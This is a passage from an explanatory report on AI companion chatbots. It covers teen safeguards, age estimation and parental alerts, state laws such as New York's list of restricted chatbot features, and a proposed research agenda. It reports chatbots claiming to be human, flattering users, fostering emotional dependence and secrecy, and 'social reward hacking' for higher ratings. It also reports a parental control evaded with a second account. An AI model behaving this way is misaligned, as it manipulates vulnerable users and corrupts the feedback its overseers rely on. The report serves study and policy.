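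Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because they come from families who lost someone and rarely from people a chatbot helped. Pierre's widow and the 30 students all made claims about what would have happened without a chatbot, and nobody can check such a claim from a single case. These claims deserve to be taken seriously, but comparing how many there are on each side can't show whether chatbots save more people than they harm.

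A companion could plausibly help someone through a crisis, because suicidal impulses often pass and a chatbot is available at any hour to people who wouldn't tell anyone else. But a companion that agrees with a user's despair could also do harm, and companion apps mostly responded badly to the simulated adolescents in crisis. The trials of therapy chatbots were too small and too selective to show whether chatbots help or harm people in crisis. The students' reports are a good reason to study whether companions can prevent suicide, but they don't justify relying on one in place of a crisis line or a person who can visit.

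## What do developers and laws do to protect users?

Several large developers now keep teenagers away from companion-style chatbots or let parents supervise their conversations, and twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Few people outside the companies have tested whether these measures work. Adults get much less protection than minors, mostly notices that the chatbot is AI and referrals to crisis services. New York's newest law, the most ambitious so far, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and restricts flattery, memory and simulated relationships for every user whom a company hasn't determined to be an adult.

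### Shutting teenagers out

Character.AI made the most drastic change. After several lawsuits, it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours of these chats a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says parents can see reports on their child's activity and time on the platform.

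A ban like this depends on knowing who is under 18. While Character.AI was still preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily fake it. The company promised a new age-assurance system, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described immediate questions about how it would work. The ban is also company policy, so if the company's bankruptcy brings in a new owner, that owner could relax it wherever the law allows.

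Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use Claude and says it disables accounts that show signs of belonging to someone under 18, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Replika is also meant for adults, but in 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined its maker, Luka, €5 million and found that the app's age checks were still inadequate, two years after the authority's first order against the company.

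In a January 2026 update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version, but would still let them use its general assistant, Meta AI. The pause also applied to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software flagged as probable teenagers. Pausing only the characters makes sense if they are riskier than assistants, as the exercise with simulated adolescents in crisis suggested. But the British teenagers who said they had used an AI companion mostly preferred ChatGPT, so the pause leaves teenagers with the kind of chatbot that many of them already confide in.

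### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from the age of 13, so it has to tell teenagers from adults. Its software estimates a user's age from signals such as the account's age, when and how the person uses it, and any age they have stated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the more protective settings. Adults wrongly flagged as under 18 can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts*.

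Even an accurate system would wrongly restrict many adults, because most users are adults. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the software correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults, and ten minors would still get the adult version. Applying the protective settings in doubtful cases would catch more of those ten but restrict more adults.

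Those adults can then either accept a limited chatbot or give information about themselves to another company. Alex Ambrose proposes a way to avoid this in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Parents would mark a child's phone or computer as belonging to a minor when they set it up, and the device would pass that signal to apps and websites. Adults would not have to prove anything. But the signal would protect only children whose parents switched it on, and children who confide in chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to may be the least likely to have parents who do this.

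### Alerts to parents

On 5 October 2026, Meta began letting parents who supervise a teenager's account see which topics the teenager had raised in the Meta AI app over the past seven days, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). Parents cannot see the conversations themselves. Meta had introduced similar summaries for the assistant inside its other apps in April. Parents see a topic even when the chatbot declined to discuss it, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

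Since July, Meta has also alerted supervising parents if a conversation suggests that their child may be considering suicide or self-harm. Software flags the conversation, and a person at the company reviews it before the alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta says it will "err on the side of caution". Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada as the first countries to get the alerts. Meta is also building a way to call emergency services when someone seems at imminent risk.

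OpenAI offers similar protections. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), parents with linked accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive warnings in a few high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders. The teenage version also suggests breaks and repeatedly identifies itself as AI.

An alert could save a life if a parent acts on it. But teenagers who know that their parents might be alerted may stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot and not tell anyone else either. If the parents are the cause of the distress, an alert could make things worse. To judge whether the alerts do more good than harm, researchers would need to know how many real crises they catch, how many alarms are false and what families do next. Meta's announcement says the company made more than 19,000 emergency referrals across Facebook and Instagram in the previous year,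 but it doesn't include any of this information.

Parental controls also work only on the account they cover. In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, got round ChatGPT's new controls in about five minutes by signing out and creating another account. OpenAI has since added age estimation, which should eventually flag some of these second accounts, but it relies partly on patterns of use over time, which a new account doesn't yet have.

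### Rules on emotional reliance

Some developers have also published rules on how their models should handle attachment. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Claude can give emotional support but should care whether the person has other sources of support. Compliance with this guidance is harder to check because Claude must make a judgement about the person's life, whereas OpenAI's rules for teenagers exclude a phrase like "I missed you" whatever its effect.

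In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the version before. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and used software to mark the answers. The figure shows that training can change the model's behaviour, but not that users became less dependent. The company now publishes results for teenagers in the reports that accompany its models. These cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but not dependence.

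A developer's written rules can also permit harmful behavior. In August 2025 Reuters revealed, from a leaked document, that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing this. Outsiders would have struggled to prove that the rules allowed such conversations by testing the chatbots, because a few bad replies can look like accidents.

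In the independent tests described earlier, companion apps mostly handled simulated crises badly, and some still claimed to be human in November 2026. By then, laws in three states required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

### What twelve states require

Tobey and colleagues compared the twelve state laws in September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Except in Rhode Island and under New York's older law, companies have extra duties towards minors, such as blocking sexual content, avoiding tricks that prolong use and giving parents some control.

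The laws differ on which chatbots they cover. Most apply to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which would include ordinary assistants. Many people do turn to those assistants for company, but the broader definition also applies rules meant to protect lonely teenagers to products that people mostly use for work. Every state law except Hawaii's does exempt narrow uses such as customer service.

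New York's older law shows that a disclosure rule may do little. It requires a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human, according to WSHU (2025). In the *Self-Expansion Through AI* survey, people with AI companions spent an average of five and a half hours a week talking to them, or about 47 minutes a day, so most would rarely talk long enough to see a second notice. Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, would have seen several a day, but he already knew that ChatGPT was an AI, and his mistake was believing what it told him about mathematics.

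Washington's law requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states forbid this only with minors. It targets answers like the "flesh and blood" one that Phillips received. This rule is better justified than repeated reminders, because it stops a false statement and doesn't interrupt people who aren't confused. It could still spoil some harmless role-play, since a character who says "I'm only human" is arguably making the forbidden claim.

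Connecticut's law has the strictest test. Most states ask companies to take reasonable measures against harmful conversations with minors, while Connecticut forbids offering a minor a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A scripted program might pass, because its makers can read every reply it can give. A generative model can produce almost any sentence if someone pushes it hard enough, so on a literal reading the law comes close to banning generative companions for minors. A court might instead ask what a chatbot is likely to do in normal use. Until one does, a cautious company has good reason to exclude minors.

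State laws also differ in how hard a company must try to identify minors. Most apply their duties only if the company knew, or should have known, that a user was under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk that a user could reach sexually explicit material. A rule based on knowledge alone would give companies a reason not to ask users' ages, and adding "should have known" only partly corrects this. A duty to estimate age removes that reason but raises the privacy problems of age checks.

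The rules on crises are the least controversial, but they vary in quality. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires companies to draw on clinical expertise in choosing that response, and Hawaii requires evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts. Without such requirements, a company could comply by displaying a telephone number and continuing the conversation.

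### New York's twelve restricted features

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law, S9051B. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that one of its sponsors, Alex Bores, cited Raine's death as a reason for it. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines an "unsafe" feature as one with which a chatbot, at any point in a conversation, does any of the following:

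1. It suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, whether as a real person or a fictional character.
2. It states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them.
3. It presents a reply as its own opinion, or makes an emotional appeal.
4. It flatters the user or is sycophantic.
5. It raises the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response to what they said.
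6. It uses health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago.
7. It deceives minors about being a machine without feelings.
8. It simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the state's attorney general identifies in regulations.
9. It promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. It encourages the user to keep their conversations secret, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help.
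11. It puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails.
12. It produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The law covers any generative AI that holds a continuing, adaptive conversation, so it applies to both ChatGPT and Replika. It exempts business tools for internal use, as well as customer service, research and technical chatbots that can't discuss anything else. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, along with damages, an order to stop, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

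The evidence for these restrictions varies widely. Forbidding chatbots to encourage children to self-harm or keep secrets needs no trial to justify it. The restriction on sycophancy has some experimental support, since one sycophantic conversation made people less willing to repair a quarrel. Restricting simulated relationships is a reasonable precaution because warm chatbots increased attachment in the British trial, although they did no measurable harm to health and all the participants were adults.

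The memory rule has the least evidence behind it. In the same trial, access to earlier conversations barely changed how attached people became. The rule might still protect privacy, since a company has less reason to keep what users confide if its chatbot can't use it later. But the rule restricts only how the chatbot uses the information in conversation and doesn't itself require the company to delete it.

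The New York law could also get in the way of crisis care. Suppose a 16-year-old mentions suicide on Monday night and returns on Wednesday to ask for help with an essay. A good listener would ask how they were. Under the law, a chatbot that asked would be using mental health information from an earlier session and bringing up the user's emotions unprompted. The law makes no exception for safety. Oregon requires a stronger response to a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, which is easier if the chatbot can use what it learned in earlier sessions.

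### One message under the law

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo tells Maya, the imaginary companion, that she failed a chemistry test and feels stupid. The week before, she mentioned that her parents were separating. The table breaks Maya's reply into parts.

| Part of Maya's reply | Restricted feature | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I missed you today." | Suggesting human emotions; implying a relationship | Clear |
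| "With your parents splitting up, no wonder you couldn't study." | Using personal information from an earlier session | Clear, even though the remark is kind and may be true |
| "You're the cleverest person I know." | Flattery | Clear |
| "How are you feeling about everything else?" | Raising emotions unprompted | Uncertain, because she mentioned feeling stupid |
| "Don't tell your mum about the test. Tell me instead." | Encouraging her not to seek help from an appropriate adult | Clear |

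A more cautious reply might be: "One failed test doesn't make you stupid. Shall we go through the questions you got wrong? Your teacher could help too." This keeps most of what would help her and removes the parts meant to make her need Maya. It probably complies, but the law doesn't define flattery. If Maya had added "That was a brave thing to admit", a lawyer could argue either way about whether that was flattery. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), an earlier draft restricted flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety, but legislators removed that condition. The law also doesn't specify whether four or five restricted features in one message count as one violation or several.

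The restriction on human characters has odder results. A chatbot that answered a history student's questions as Abraham Lincoln would be presenting itself as a real human. Teachers have long used role-play like this, and the student would not be fooled. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, The Business Council, which represents New York employers, objected to an earlier version of the bill partly on these grounds. It argued that the definitions would cover educational tools and in effect ban minors from useful technology. "Ban" is too strong for the final law, because a company can offer minors a plainer chatbot, but a company worried about penalties might decide that excluding minors is cheaper.

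The free speech objection is strongest against the restrictions on flattery and opinions, because they regulate what a chatbot says and not just who may use it. The judge in Garcia's case left open whether chatbot output is speech. If it is, courts may ask New York to show that ordinary praise harms children, which would be difficult with current research. The restrictions are also vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, asked in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

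Similar disputes over social media are already in court. NetChoice, a technology trade association, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a different law that makes websites display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). But courts have recently accepted some limits on minors' access. The Supreme Court allowed age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, and a federal appeals court sided with Ohio in June 2026 over a law restricting minors' use of social media. In Techdirt's *netchoice* coverage, Mike Masnick criticises both decisions as a retreat from free speech. Given these decisions, New York's age checks may be easier to defend than its rule on flattery.

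### Adults who must prove their age

Adults in New York won't have to prove their age to use a chatbot unless it has the restricted features. A company may offer those features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a "covered minor." A company that never checks must therefore treat everyone as a minor, even though the law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually *knows* to be under 18.

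The law could greatly affect adults who haven't gone through an age check. If a widower talks to Replika about his wife, it could no longer bring up what he told it yesterday, say it was glad to see him or respond to his grief by asking how he was sleeping. Judging by what happened in 2023, some users would experience this as losing a companion. If the widower proves that he is an adult, Replika can keep doing all of this. Under this law, the company could then also let it flatter him and urge him to keep secrets, because all twelve restrictions end with the age check and New York has left the manipulation of lonely adults to other laws.

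Until the state's own regulations on age checks apply, companies must choose reasonable methods that are hard to get round. They may take a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. Companies must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the information straight after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. These are real protections, particularly compared with what happened to Character.AI's chat records. Software that estimates age from behaviour might also count as a reasonable method, and many adults would then not notice the check.

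Privacy remains a problem, though, because someone who talks to a chatbot about an affair, an abortion or a violent husband may not trust a promise to delete their data. They may settle for the restricted version or stop talking to the chatbot. Nobody knows how many people would react this way, or whether losing that support would do more harm than the checks prevent.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that makes chatbot developers assess the risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit. California thus makes companies produce evidence about their own products, while New York decided in advance which features are unsafe. California's approach suits a field in which researchers still disagree about what does harm, provided that auditors test how chatbots behave and don't just check that the paperwork exists.

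### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

A company that operates nationwide may have to follow all these laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. Ambrose argues that a patchwork of rules would burden companies without protecting children much. The laws do create a burden where they differ, as Oregon's and New York's do on repeated signs of crisis, but the burden is smaller where they agree, as all twelve do on disclosure and crisis referral. A company can also apply the strictest rule everywhere, which would let one state's legislature decide how chatbots talk to users in every state.

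Congress could replace the patchwork with a single law. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks for chatbot users generally. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would instead let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications. The CHATBOT Act would take less away from teenagers who benefit from a chatbot, but it would give less protection to those whose parents don't use the controls.

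Ambrose prefers parental controls too, and advises legislators not to ban chatbots for minors, set time limits or "scapegoat sycophancy". The evidence so far gives some support to the doubts about bans and time limits, because no study has identified a safe number of minutes or shown that a ban makes teenagers better off. It gives less support to the advice on sycophancy, because sycophancy did measurable harm in an experiment.

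Congress had done little to regulate AI by late October 2026, according to ABC News. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate it either. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the national law he asked for would still let states protect children.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Replika's maker, to explain how their companion-like chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm and handle personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders under a power meant for studying an industry, so it wasn't accusing the companies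 of breaking the law, but it could bring cases later based on what it learns.

### The European Union, China and Britain

The European Union regulates AI companions mainly through its general AI law, the AI Act. Since August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, as it arguably is with an app that calls itself an AI companion. The act also bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability, but only where these seriously distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It probably wouldn't ban a teasing hint that keeps a user chatting for another 80 seconds. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent.

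China has written rules specifically for chatbots that imitate people. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide. The draft also prohibited companies from obstructing users who wanted to leave, which addresses manipulative goodbyes more directly than the American laws do. It would also have barred companies from simulating the relatives of elderly users. The final rules took effect in July 2026 and bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. A human takeover may not be safer than a helpline number, because it requires the company to monitor intimate conversations, and Chinese users have particular reason to worry about who else might read them.

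Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was written with social media and search engines in mind. It covers a chatbot if users can share what it produces or the characters they make, as they can on Character.AI, or if it searches the web. A companion that only talks privately to one person can fall outside most of the act. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers deal with illegal content. That would help with a chatbot that encourages suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain. It wouldn't affect a chatbot so agreeable that a lonely user stops calling friends, because nothing it says is illegal.

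## What should researchers study next, and how?

The most useful next studies would change one feature of a companion chatbot at a time, follow users for about a year, and measure how they get on with other people as well as how they feel. Nobody seems to have run a trial like this for that long, and detecting a small effect would require several thousand people per group. Researchers have proposed several research programmes, which differ mainly in the problem they address. Some researchers worry that a chatbot changes what its user wants, some look for particular features that do harm, and others ask what people can rightly expect of an artificial friend or therapist.

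### When the chatbot changes what its user wants

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that the usual approach treats a person's goals as fixed in advance and unaffected by the system. This assumption doesn't hold for companions. Someone who talks to Maya, the imaginary companion, every night for a year may come to want more reassurance and less challenge, and may also judge her replies more generously. Maya would then have changed both the goal she is supposed to serve and the feedback her developer uses to check whether she serves it. *Socioaffective alignment* means aligning a system with its user's goals while taking this influence into account.

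The main danger they describe is *social reward hacking*. In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. A chatbot does this socially when it uses flattery or displays of emotion to win higher ratings or longer conversations in ways that harm the user's well-being. Training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it.

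Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues set out three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need:

- *Present against future well-being* (the need for competence). A chatbot can give people what they want now or challenge them for their long-term good. It might, for example, make a user attempt a difficult message to a friend before offering to write it.
- *Autonomy* (the need to make one's own choices). A user's choices may stop being their own if the system that helps them choose has also shaped their preferences.
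- *AI company against human bonds* (the need for relatedness). A companion may relieve loneliness and also make human relationships harder to keep up.

Experiments can settle only part of this. A trial could show that a companion chatbot that challenges its users more leaves them better off after a year but less comforted each evening, and people could still disagree about whether the benefit was worth the lost comfort. Autonomy is the hardest to measure, because someone whose wishes have changed will sincerely endorse the new ones. Researchers could ask people at the start what they want from their social lives, then show them their answers a year later, after a few weeks without the chatbot. This wouldn't be decisive, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

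The third dilemma is the easiest to test, and researchers have begun. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study by Lujain Ibrahim's team of how three weeks of sycophantic conversations affected people's view of their relationships. According to the study's title, human interaction came to feel more effortful and less satisfying. A longer trial would be needed to show whether people who feel this way see less of their friends.

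### From traits to harms

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by the computer scientist Bradley Knox and colleagues, is more useful to someone designing an experiment. It describes 18 potentially harmful traits, four of them in detail, and links each trait to possible causes and harms. One trait is that the relationship has no natural endpoint, which may be because software doesn't age and companies want to keep subscribers. Users could then feel guilty about leaving, spend less time with other people and spend money out of a sense of duty. One Replika user quoted in the paper had stopped talking to his companion for about a day, troubled that she might one day be left alone or erased. Knox and colleagues stress that all these links between causes, traits and harms are hypotheses.

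Researchers could test some of these links cheaply. In the 1990s, neglected Tamagotchi virtual pets died and upset their young owners, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved out. Researchers could recruit people who already plan to leave a companion chatbot and randomly give them either an abrupt ending or a story in which the character moves on. Comparing the two groups' guilt and grief a month later would show whether the ending matters, and nobody would have to form an attachment for the sake of the study.

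Another trait is anxious attachment, in which a companion demands reassurance or acts resentful of the user's friends. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love, and participants described feeling responsible for their companions' emotional well-being. Interviews can't show how common the trait is or whether it keeps people at home. A trial could give users who are already attached either a companion with this trait or one that says "Enjoy your time with friends!"

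Knox and colleagues also worry that people will protect AI systems that seem to suffer. In one version, which they call the *empathic shutdown problem*, people may refuse to switch off a companion even if they believe it is dangerous. A 2018 experiment they cite offers some support. People were more likely to leave a small robot on if it fearfully objected to being switched off, and many of them gave compassion as a reason. But the robot was harmless, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do in a real emergency.

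By their definition, a companion harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Even a product that helps a lonely man could therefore count as harmful, because a better one would have helped him more. Researchers should keep the two comparisons separate because they inform different decisions. Regulators considering a ban need to know how users would fare without companions, but to write design rules they need to compare one design with another. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots randomly assigned people only between designs, so it can inform design rules but not a decision about a ban.

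### What an artificial friend owes

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can judge a chatbot's reply without knowing the chatbot's role. In its example, a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This may be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor, but it looks like a fault in a wellness app.

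They build on a model in which relationships serve four functions: care, transaction (fair exchange), hierarchy and mating. Each kind of relationship combines these functions differently. People expect close friends to help each other according to need without tracking who owes what, but they expect a shop and its customers to keep track. A companion app mixes care and transaction, because the character offers care while the company sells a service.

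In 2025, Reinecke, Earp and three colleagues proposed a way to find out which norms people apply to AI. One group rates how much each function should be part of a given role. A second group then judges particular acts, such as an AI friend teasing someone who is sad. If the first group's ratings predict the second group's judgements, the norms explain why people find some acts acceptable and others not.

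In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues report the first results, from 432 American adults. Participants were asked to imagine a world ten years ahead and given descriptions of relationships either between two people or between a person and a superintelligent AI. They often resisted applying norms of care and romance to the AI. They also wanted humans to have at least equal authority in nearly every role, so that even a student would have as much authority as an AI teacher. But these were opinions about an imaginary machine, and people who already have an AI partner may think differently. The next survey should include them, and should question new users again after some months to see whether their expectations change.

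Earp and colleagues acknowledge that knowing what people expect doesn't settle what a developer should do. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, propose minimum conditions for any relationship with an AI assistant. Users remain free to decide what else they want from it. The relationship should benefit the user, leave room for personal growth and respect the user's autonomy. The fourth condition, care, falls mainly on the developer, who has a duty to attend to users' needs because it has power over people who depend on its product.

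Their recommendations are specific enough to test. Developers shouldn't design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by having them say they missed the user, and could learn from therapists, who are friendly but keep an emotional distance. This is harder with a general-purpose assistant, because its role can change mid-conversation. A teenager learning to code with an AI tutor may confide in it, and it is unclear whether the AI should then follow a tutor's norms or a counsellor's.

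### Questions and measurements

Sociologists ask which people turn to chatbots and why. In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (2026), Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius draw on two theories. Resource substitution theory predicts that people with the fewest other sources of support gain most from a new one, while power-dependence theory predicts that people with the fewest alternatives become most dependent. Both could be true of the same person, which would explain why isolated users seem to benefit most from companions in some studies and fare worst in others. To test this, researchers should count the people each participant can turn to for support before the trial starts, then measure both loneliness and dependence.

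Researchers from Microsoft, Google and several universities organised a workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, to work towards a shared research agenda. The table lists questions that such an agenda could include, based on the disputes covered so far.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a companion replace time with people? | Random assignment, with daily records of social contact before and during a year of use |
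| Does pleasure turn into dependence? | Weekly ratings of enjoyment, along with whether people return once nobody pays them and whether they can manage a planned week without it |
| Do users' social skills improve or decline? | Ratings of a real disagreement by people who don't know who used a chatbot |
| Who gains and who is harmed? | Changes in loneliness and dependence, compared by how much support people had at the start |
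| Do reminders that a chatbot is AI help? | Random assignment to different wordings and timings, with measures of belief, distress and whether people stop seeking support |
| Does a griefbot help mourners? | Tests of grief and memory before and after use, compared with writing letters to the dead |
| Do chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide? | Health records linked, with consent, to the use of chatbots by a very large number of people |

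Researchers also need to agree on what dependence is. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and regulation. It treats overreliance separately, with signs such as difficulty disengaging, leaving important judgements to the AI and putting it before human relationships. A questionnaire based on this distinction would not classify someone as dependent just for finding a chatbot calming.

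### Why the answers are hard to get

Random assignment keeps lonely people's tendency to seek out companion chatbots from skewing the results, but many participants will never have wanted one. Researchers would do better to recruit people who are about to install a companion app, give half of them the app at once and ask the rest to wait. Few would wait a year, so longer studies could instead randomly vary one feature among existing users who agree to take part.

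Studies also need to follow people for longer. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) notes that most research on relationships between people and AI still covers a single session. It argues that these relationships can change abruptly, when a session feels alienating or unexpectedly close. A questionnaire every few months would miss most of these moments, so long studies also need short, frequent questionnaires.

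The product may change before a long study ends. Kirk and colleagues avoided this in the British trial by using an openly released model that no company could update. A frozen model gradually becomes unlike anything people use, but they also placed commercial models on their scale of warmth, so a finding about a given degree of warmth can still inform decisions about next year's products. If researchers have already been measuring users for some months, they can also treat a sudden update as a natural experiment.

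Companies hold most records of how people ordinarily use these chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues see promise in projects that let people donate their chats, although donors are self-selected and their chats may contain private information about other people. They also recommend *dynamic consent*, in which researchers keep asking for permission as a study goes on. People who agree to share small talk may later discuss more private matters, such as a divorce.

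The hardest obstacle is ethical. Researchers shouldn't assign suicidal people to a clingy chatbot to study the effects, but excluding them leaves out those who might be most affected. Researchers could instead have a language model play the vulnerable user. Mitchell and colleagues support such simulations for dangerous situations but warn that they become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal risks missing from the model's training data. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues want research on real interactions in natural settings. Researchers can combine the two approaches by using simulations to screen out chatbots that give dangerous replies, then testing the remaining ones in a trial that includes people at some risk, provided that clinicians monitor the participants and agree beforehand on when to stop.

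Researchers could use new laws to study chatbots' effects without random assignment. They could measure teenagers' loneliness, chatbot use and social contact in several states, including New York, before New York's restrictions take effect, then compare how these change afterwards. The comparison would be imperfect, because states differ in other ways and companies may apply one state's rules everywhere, but it would cover real products and people who aren't paid to use them.

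### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a year with a companion changes loneliness, compared with a year without one. They can work out how many people they need as follows:

1. *Choose the smallest difference worth detecting.* Here it is 0.1 standard deviations. If scores on the short UCLA loneliness scale had a standard deviation of 2 points, this would be 0.2 points, as if one person in five moved by a single point.
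2. *Decide how often to risk being wrong.* By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, which corresponds to a value of 1.96 on the normal curve. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. This is called 80% power, and it corresponds to 0.84.
3. *Combine the two values.* Their sum is 2.80, and its square is about 7.85. Doubling this gives 15.7, because chance affects the averages of both groups.
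4. *Divide by the square of the difference.* 15.7 ÷ 0.1² = 1,570 people in each group, or "arm".
5. *Allow for people who leave.* If only 37% remain after a year, as in the Character.AI survey, each arm must start with 1,570 ÷ 0.37, or about 4,200 people. Two arms need about 8,500.

As a formula, with *d* for the difference in standard deviations, the number who must finish in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

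Because the difference is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed. The formula also gives the smallest difference that a trial of a given size can reliably detect. With about 99 people per arm, roughly the size of the groups in the Canadian student trial, that difference is √(15.7 ÷ 99), or about 0.4. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect four times as large as the one in this example. With 4,000 per arm, the smallest detectable difference is 0.06, the figure in the French researchers' plan.

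Recruiting 4,200 people per arm so that 1,570 remain would make the trial precise enough, but it wouldn't remove the bias caused by dropout. If people who were upset by the companion are the most likely to leave, the results will make it look better than it is. Money may therefore be better spent on keeping people in the study, including those who have stopped using the app. The British trial kept 89% of its participants for four weeks, though keeping that many for a year would be much harder. At that rate, each arm would need only about 1,760 recruits.

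If half of the people given a companion never open it, the average difference falls to 0.05 and each arm needs 6,280 people at the end instead of 1,570. Researchers can reduce the number needed by measuring loneliness at the start and adjusting for it. If starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment would cut the original 1,570 to about 800. Even the largest of these trials would be too small to detect very rare harms. If a companion caused a psychotic episode in 1 user in 10,000 each year, an arm of 4,200 people would probably contain no cases.

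### Training for weeks instead of single replies

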